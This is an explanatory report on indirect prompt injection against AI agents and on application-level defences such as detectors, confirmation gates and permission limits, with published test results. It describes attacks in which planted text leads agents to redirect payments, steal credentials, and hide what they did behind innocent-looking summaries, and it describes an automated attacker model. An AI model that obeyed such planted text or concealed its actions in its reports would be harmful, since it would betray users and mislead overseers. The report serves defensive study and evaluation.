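# Application-level safeguards for AI agents: injection detection and confirmation gates alongside model-level defences

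## How agents are hijacked and where safeguards can sit

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a user's goal by calling tools in a loop. The software around the model, called the application, passes it text, runs the tools and handles communication with the user. Companies now sell agents that answer email, shop, browse the web and write code, and most of these jobs involve reading text that strangers wrote. A stranger can put instructions in that text, and if the model follows them, it acts with the user's accounts and permissions. Developers train models to resist such instructions, and they also build checks and limits into the application to reduce the damage if a model follows them anyway.

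### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The application assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to do something, such as fetch a page or send an email. The application runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

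The model can act on the outside world only by writing requests for the application to carry out, so ordinary code can always intervene before the application does so. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a hostile sentence in the third tool result is still in the prompt when the thirtieth arrives, unless the application has cut or summarised the history.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox, pay bills from the user's bank account and send email. The user asks it to pay this month's electricity bill. The model requests a mailbox search, and the application returns five messages. The model finds the invoice, copies the amount and account number, and requests a payment. The application makes the payment and adds the receipt to the model's input, and the model reports back to the user. If a thief had sent one of the five messages and included text, invisible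 on screen, that directs AI assistants to pay a different account, that text would have reached the model by the same route as the invoice.

Criminals have already tried similar attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by the security company Barracuda, whose examples include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summarising the inbox. The AI was to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Later the same month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reported an invoice fraud campaign with instructions aimed at email agents.

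### Why the model has no firm boundary between instruction and data

Prompts label text by its source. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool output has its own type. But the labels are in the same stream of text as everything else. Models learn to follow the labels, but no software enforces them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

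Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database can never run data as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be fixed this way. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classical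 kind, but he thinks they can only make attacks on language models less likely and less damaging. OpenAI holds much the same view. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenters add an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part.

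Even a perfect score would not make the mailbox assistant safe, because it has to take an account number from an email to pay the bill. A forged invoice could supply the wrong number without containing a hidden instruction.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's. US government researchers also call this agent hijacking. The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first the attacks came mostly from users typing messages meant to override a chatbot's rules or extract its hidden instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Once a model retrieves outside text, they explained, an attacker can target it without having access to it, by placing instructions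 in something it will read. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Their scenarios included a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and sends it out.

For safeguard design, the two forms differ mainly in whether the user is the attacker or the victim. Asking for approval is pointless when the user is the one trying to override a chatbot's rules. In an indirect injection the user is the victim, so the application can show them what is about to happen and expect an honest answer. Every confirmation gate (a point at which an action waits until a person approves it) depends on that honesty.

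According to Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a hijacked agent usually harms the user by leaking their data or by doing something in their name that they never intended. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the mailbox assistant, incoming email is a source, since anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the payment and email tools are sinks.

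Attackers are using this technique more often on the open web, though so far with little skill. Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran its own study, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so Google's search did not cover private mailboxes.

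### Five places for a defence

The thief's message passes through several stages before any money is transferred. A defence can act at each stage, or limit beforehand what the agent can do.

| Place | What a defence could do in the mailbox example |
|---|---|
| Inside the model | Training leads the model to ignore the planted passage |
| Content coming in | The application strips invisible text from emails, or scores each one for signs of injection, before the model reads it |
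| The proposed action | Code compares the payee with a list of known billers |
| The person's approval | The payment waits until the user has seen the payee and the amount |
| What the agent can reach | The bank account has a low spending limit, or the assistant has no payment tool while it reads mail from strangers |

The first is the model-level defence. The company that trains the model supplies it, and an application developer mostly has to accept it as is. The other four are application-level safeguards.

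Safeguards for incoming content range from simple cleaning to machine learning. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks or re-encodes outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the user's words. An injection detector scores content, screens or tool calls for signs of injection, and the application blocks or flags anything that scores too high. OpenAI is sceptical of relying on this stage alone. The most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, and OpenAI's engineers report that filters on incoming text do not usually catch the fully developed ones. Detecting these attacks is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

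A check on the proposed action has more structured input, since a tool call names a tool and lists its arguments, but the rule is hard to write. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, examine a published rule that allows a money transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's request and is permitted to see all the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill from a certain sender, the rule blocks a legitimate payment because the account number comes from the email rather than the request. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a named shop, the rule accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't limit the amount, which a doctored web page could inflate. Xiang and colleagues conclude that some of these decisions need a learned model that sees only a narrow, structured description of the proposed change and none of the raw text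 an attacker may have written.

Some decisions require the user's judgment, however good the model is. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. Xiang and colleagues treat such ambiguity as a more basic reason for involving people than the risk of an action. Products already involve the user at certain points. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot drafts an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. ChatGPT's agent pauses before it completes a purchase, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises users to check then that the action looks right and any information being shared is appropriate. The pause has to come before the action because the agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful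 attack in which an agent, asked to check for urgent mail, marked a message about a critical deadline as read and then gave the user an innocent-looking summary that omitted it.

Limits on reach are the simplest of the five and often the most dependable. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the odds of an attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Detectors and trained resistance are probabilistic, while withholding a permission is deterministic. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the mailbox assistant from paying any bill that arrives by email, which is what the user wanted it to do. Milder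 limits block less useful work. OpenAI's browser, for instance, lets an agent do research without being logged in to the user's accounts. A limit also covers only what its builders connected to it. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex puts around its own command-line tool does not extend to tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

Checks on actions can also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. The assistant may pay last month's bill a second time, or confuse two suppliers with similar names. An injection detector won't catch these errors because there is no injection, but a person who looks at the payee and the amount can still stop the payment. The same is true when an agent pursues the wrong goal by itself. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), the US standards agency NIST mentions specification gaming, where a system meets the letter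 of its goal but misses the purpose, alongside hijacking.

Confirmation gates can also miss attacks. Barracuda's invoice email needed no tool call from the AI, only a false line in a summary that an employee would act on, so a gate on the agent's own payments would not have been triggered.

### Measuring a safeguard

Published results use several rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,020 emails arrive and 20 of them contain injections. A detector flags 15 of those 20 and 10 of the 1,000 harmless emails.

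- Recall is the share of truly bad items that a check catches: 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are its misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad: 15 of 25, or 60%.

Precision depends on the share of emails that are bad as well as on the detector. With 10,000 harmless emails and the same 20 bad ones, the same detector would raise 100 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 13%.

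The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it can be measured for a whole system. For example, a detector might flag 15 of 20 injections, which the application then discards. Of the five that get through, the model ignores three and requests a payment for each of the other two. The user refuses one payment and approves the other. The attacker has succeeded once in 20 attempts, a rate of 5%, although the detector missed a quarter of the injections.

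Studies define attempts and successes differently. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. In most scenarios, a success required both the harmful action and a final reply that gave no sign of it. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

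Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the success rate. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of five malicious tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. An attacker can send 25 emails as easily as one, so the second measure is more realistic for a mailbox assistant.

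## How far models resist injected instructions unaided

Training has made models much better at ignoring planted instructions. In January 2025, OpenAI's web agent still failed on about a quarter of a small set of hard cases. By September 2026, OpenAI's best model failed on about one in 500 of the indirect attacks in the company's main internal test. The two figures come from different tests. There is also a serious argument that the failure rate can't reach zero for an agent that has to act on what it reads.

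### How companies train resistance

The simplest method is to train the model on examples. Each example contains a user's request, outside content with an instruction planted in it, and a target response that carries out the request and ignores the planted text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training of this general kind, in which the model works through concrete challenges that include recognising and withstanding injection attempts. Researchers also train models on comparisons, as they did with SecAlign, a version of Meta's open Llama model. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes two responses to the same input, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted text, and trains the model to make the first more likely.

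Examples can't cover every case, so companies also train models to follow a ranking of the roles in the prompt, in which text from a tool has no authority of its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test of whether the model obeys the system message over the user. The system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get it to say the phrase. A stranger's email ranks below both the system message and the user, so a model that applied the ranking perfectly would never take orders from one. But users often ask an agent to act on an email, and the ranking doesn't determine how much of it they want the agent to act on.

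Training also needs a large supply of attacks, and human testers find good ones too slowly to fill a training set. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, to build an automated system to attack its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). OpenAI introduced that system's successor, GPT-Red, in *GPT‑Red* (2026).

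GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of defending models that were training at the same time. Each exercise specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red received a reward when an attack worked. The defenders received a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to produce injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

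GPT-Red is much better than people at finding attacks that work. OpenAI rebuilt the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues and had both GPT-Red and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited reach with attacks hidden in images. Models trained against it may therefore be less resistant to those kinds of attack.

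Training against GPT-Red and its precursors has cut failures sharply. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked whether the model was safer only because it did less, and found its general capabilities unaffected.

### The published figures

OpenAI's first figures are for Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests on 31 scenarios. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no mitigations and 47% with instructions in the prompt. The final, trained model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI had collected these scenarios because each had fooled some older version of the model, so the rates are a poor guide to how Operator would have done against a typical attack.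 OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning.

Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal. The company tested the model without the product's other safeguards and compared it with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on o3. The table gives the share of attacks each resisted.

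| Test | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | not reported | not reported | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, cases from human testers | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch, visual browser | 58% | 75% | 67% |

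ChatGPT agent has a nearly perfect score in the top row but fails a third of the time in the bottom one, so a single quoted figure could reflect either result. It also did slightly worse than the older o3 version of Operator on both kinds of visual-browser data theft, so resistance didn't rise steadily from one release to the next.

By 2026 OpenAI's models scored so well on its older injection tests that the company replaced those tests with attacks generated by GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that the model failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports that resistance to these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra in September, which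 means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

This comparison is the best evidence so far that training works, because it uses the same test for both models. But OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then measured it with GPT-Red's attacks. A model can learn to resist one attacker without becoming equally resistant to others. OpenAI guarded against this in its separate tests of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

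The gain is also uneven across the model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a sister model of Astra. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both models, Sol fails nearly fourteen times as often as Astra. A developer who picks a different model from the same family could lose most of the improvement.

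Astra appeared less resistant to attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a firm that runs public attack competitions, tested it on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. Gray Swan estimated that attackers would succeed at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the 8.5% figure doesn't measure the model's resistance alone.

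Anthropic's results also depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Later models improved on coding. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate for adaptive attacks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Adaptive attacks are revised against the particular defence they face. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions, had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

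Both companies have since documented newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Developers choosing a model now should look for figures that match its exact version and their intended use.

### Capability alone does not bring resistance

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models did not become harder to hijack simply by becoming more capable. They ran 19 models as agents on 40 jobs such as debugging, file management and deploying software. Each agent worked in an isolated container and could issue one shell command per turn. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack where the agent would come across them, including in file names, configuration files and terminal output. The attacks were meant to steal credentials, damage data, gain administrator rights, disable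 protections or bring in untrusted software.

The study produced 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without added defences. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had changed what the agent did. By that measure, attacks on undefended runs succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. People who checked a sample found that the judge tended to miss compromises, so the true average may be higher.

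Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a required step in the task and carried it out along with the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have seen nothing wrong. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, but the smallest Qwen model did best in its family. Across models, attack success correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

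Some of the low attack success rates are misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. A separate check for concrete traces, such as stolen files or altered credentials, gave a rate of 11.4% for the same model. Only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its completion rate on the user's tasks dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work.

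The software around the model also affected the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since models vary from run to run and the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded. Even so, an attack success rate measured in one application is a poor guide to the rate in another.

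Developers can improve a model's resistance without retraining it. On a subset of especially successful attacks, explicit warnings in the prompt cut the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%, a much larger effect than OpenAI saw from prompting Operator. The warnings also lowered task completion for some models, including a drop of 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B.

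The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't cover any model trained against the finished GPT-Red. Its results still fit well with OpenAI's, because general ability didn't protect the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, and OpenAI's large gains came from training aimed at injection.

### The argument that some injections will always work

Better training may help only up to a point. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual view of an attack as an instruction hidden in data is too simple. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The same wording is harmless if the approval is real and an attack if it isn't.

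Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. Their argument can be illustrated with the bill-paying mailbox assistant, which receives a supplier's email announcing a new bank account.

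1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts outside the text. Paying the new account is right if the supplier has changed banks and wrong if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox.
2. The agent can verify only some of those facts. It may be able to confirm that the email came from the supplier's address, but not who wrote it.
3. An attacker can supply whatever the agent can't verify. The thief's email can match a genuine one word for word and contradict nothing that the agent has checked.
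4. An agent's decision can depend only on what it observes. Since it observes the same thing in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both.

The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, and training that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. For example, an agent that pays 90% of the time pays nine thieves in ten and turns away one honest supplier in ten.

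The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether real deployments contain many such indistinguishable pairs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that any given deployment has them. They argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them, and they expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision.

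OpenAI's measured gains suggest that these pairs are rare among the attacks companies now test. If an attack were indistinguishable from a legitimate request, a model could resist it only by refusing the legitimate request too. GPT-5.6 became far more resistant without any loss of capability that OpenAI could measure, and Astra's failure rate then fell to 0.21% under training meant to preserve legitimate work. Nearly all the attacks in that test must have contained some clue a model could learn to use. The failure rate could keep falling for years without contradicting the impossibility result.

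However, these tests weren't designed to find the limit. Automatic scoring requires designers to define a successful attack in advance, which favours cases with a clear right answer. There is also evidence that a model can resist planted commands and still judge authority poorly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant tasks that only allowed it to read and summarise, then showed it emails that falsely claimed it had permission to reply. The ordinary Llama model replied 54.0% of the time, and SecAlign, the version trained to resist injection, replied 88.2% of the time. Both models replied almost as often to neutral emails without the false claim, so the main problem was that they didn't keep to what the user had asked for. These open models are weaker than current commercial ones, but the result shows that injection training can fail to improve a model's judgment about authority,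 or even make it worse.

Giving the agent better information can help where training doesn't. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a request the user had authorised with an unapproved request to send a message outside the organisation. Nobody was trying to deceive the agent. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also list ways to verify a doubtful claim before acting on it: checking a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, looking the claim up in outside records, or asking the user. An application can do all three, and each gives the agent a way to tell the thief from the supplier that training on the email's text could not provide.

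### Low failure rates at scale

Small failure rates still add up for agents that read a great deal. If a company's agents read ten million pages a day and one page in 10,000 contained an injection, they would encounter 1,000 injections a day. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate, about 38 of these would work. At Astra's rate, about two would, or more than 700 a year. The assumed share of poisoned pages is only illustrative, and most planted text on the open web is far cruder than GPT-Red's attacks, so the real number could be much lower. Email is more exposed because the attacker chooses who receives it. At Astra's average rate, an attacker who sent one attack of GPT-Red's quality to each of a million mailbox assistants would succeed against about 2,100.

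Averages also understate what a careful attacker can do. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tried out attacks on a simulation of the agent before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who can rehearse in this way can keep searching until they find one attack that works, then send it to every agent built on the same model, instead of sending a thousand different attacks and hoping that two work.

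## Setting up an injection detector and reading its error rates

An injection detector can catch attacks that would succeed against the model, and the application's developer can adjust or replace the detector without waiting for a new model. The developer has to decide what the detector reads, what kind of model does the scoring, and how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Published error rates depend on all three choices. How likely an alarm is to be a real attack also depends on how often the agent is attacked.

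### What the detector reads

Many detectors sit between the tools and the model. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools before they enter the agent's context, and adds a warning to anything that looks like a hijacking attempt. A detector in this position can act before the model reads the attack, but it has to classify the text without evidence of how the model would respond to it.

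An agent that works from screenshots may need a detector that reads images. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detection methods on attacks against web agents, using 991 malicious pieces of text and 2,022 malicious images alongside harmless ones. Detection of the same attack could depend heavily on whether the detector received text or an image. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, caught under 1% of fake pop-ups when it read their text but 75% when it saw the screenshots. For instructions in almost transparent page elements, it caught 92% from text and 78% from screenshots. Neither form helped with attacks that altered a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and GPT-4o flagged none of the 500 screenshots altered this way.

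The text detectors also missed most of the planted text that manipulated the agent without containing an explicit instruction. None caught more than about 8% of it. Flagging whatever any of five detectors flagged raised average recall only slightly, from 27.7% for the best single detector to 30.8%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1.7%.

A detector can instead compare the proposed tool call with what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check of this kind that developers can add to their own agents. A language model makes the comparison before the application runs each call, and then also compares the tool's output with the user's goal. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent requests a money transfer, the check flags the call. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, because a transfer is unrelated to the weather, whatever prompted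 it.

This approach misses harmful actions that fit the task. If the user asks the mailbox assistant to pay the electricity bill, a payment to a thief's account looks much like the payment the user wanted. It also misses attacks that need no tool call, like Barracuda's invoice email.

### Classifiers, prompted models and probes

The kind of detector that takes the least compute is a small text classifier, a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to output a score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) evaluated 15 downloadable detectors, nearly all of them classifiers with fewer than 600 million parameters, which is small enough to run on every tool output. Their context windows hold only 512 to 2,048 tokens, so the application has to split long documents or risk leaving the end unchecked. Most of them also receive only the text, not the user's request or the list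 of tools the agent can call.

A prompted language model can take the user's request into account and needs no special training, but it is slower. OpenAI's check had a median delay of 1.2 to 5.9 seconds depending on the model, and the slowest 5% of checks could take ten seconds or more. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, checking both the call and its output would add about three seconds per call, or two and a half minutes over 50 calls. Switching to a smaller model can make detection much worse. At a false positive rate of 1%, GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6% of the bad cases in OpenAI's test, while GPT-4.1 nano caught none.

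Prompted models are also sensitive to wording. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave one Llama model four different prompts for the same detection job. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall asked the model to act as a security analyst, and with that prompt the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A prompted detector also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to hijack it along with the agent.

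A probe reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of them, *w·h + b*, and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that injected inputs score high and clean ones low. Probing the agent's own model adds very little computation because the model already produces these numbers. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't normally give. Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the closed one and probing the open model instead.

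### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold, the score at which the application raises an alarm, catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. In one of Zhuowen Liu's tests, a classifier called PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

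Some prompted models give only a yes or no, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only reword the prompt. OpenAI's check uses a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the example settings in its documentation set the threshold at 0.7.

To set a threshold, developers run the detector on harmless examples and count how many it flags. The sample has to be large. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of detectors for single-purpose agents, set thresholds that allowed at most one false alarm in a sample of 100 harmless queries (1%). A detector that flags 3% of harmless queries in the long run would still pass that test about one time in five. The examples should also come from the agent's own work, because false positive rates on other kinds of text don't reliably predict the rate on that work.

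### The detector in Operator

OpenAI published figures for Operator's injection detector in January 2025. The detector monitored the screen while Operator worked and paused Operator when it found a suspected injection. OpenAI tuned it for high recall. On a test set with 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions (tests in which people try to break a system), it had 99% recall and 90% precision. It missed one attempt, a borderline case that Operator had resisted anyway. In a separate test on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it flagged 46.

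At 90% precision, about eight of the roughly 84 alarms on the test set were false. Precision depends on how many harmless screens OpenAI put in that set. If OpenAI had added the 13,704 normal screens, precision would have dropped to about 60% with the same detector and threshold.

OpenAI also reported that the detector's recall was at one point 79%, after testers found new attacks in a red-teaming session. OpenAI updated the detector and raised recall to 99% within a day. Retraining and re-releasing the agent's model would normally take much longer, so the speed is an advantage. But 79% is probably a better guide to the detector's recall on unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI didn't report whether it held back some of the new attacks to test the update.

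### What rare attacks do to precision

The 46 flagged screens amount to a false positive rate of 0.34% per screen, but an agent looks at many screens during a task. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of 50 screens is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁵⁰, or about 15%. In practice they probably cluster, since a site that triggers one false alarm will tend to trigger more. Some users would then see repeated alarms on their favourite sites while others saw none.

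Liu and colleagues found the same effect within single web pages. Their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. The source pages had an average of 6.7 such pieces of text, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm. A developer comparing detectors needs to know whether the published rate is per piece of text, per page, per tool output or per task.

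The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If *h* is the share of screens that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

Nobody has published a reliable value of *h* for browser agents, so the table below tries several, with Operator's recall and false positive rate.

| Hostile screens per 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
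|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 336 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 336 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 335 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 332 | 75% |

If one screen in 100,000 is hostile, only about one alarm in 340 is real. Higher recall would barely change this, because the detector already catches 99% of attacks. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double the precision. For half of the alarms to be real at this attack rate, a detector could flag no more than about one harmless screen in 100,000. To confirm that rate, the developer would have to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless screens without a single alarm, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI used.

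The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's check on tool calls. Half of the 1,000 cases in its synthetic test set were bad, so a detector with 98.6% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 99% precision on that set. If only one case in 100,000 were bad, its precision would be about 0.1%. The bad cases in the set may also be easier to detect than real ones. In the published example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up bank accounts.

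A detector with low precision can still be useful. Operator's detector would have interrupted normal work about once every 300 screens, which may be acceptable if the application responds to an alarm with only a brief interruption.

### Testing detectors on what agents actually read

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. In October 2026 Zhuowen Liu tested whether those scores predict how well a detector performs inside an agent. The study covered the 15 downloadable detectors and two prompted judges. The judges were open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they received the user's request along with each tool output.

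Liu used two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. These outputs were certain to be harmless because nobody had planted any attacks. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some injected outputs, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats long text. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

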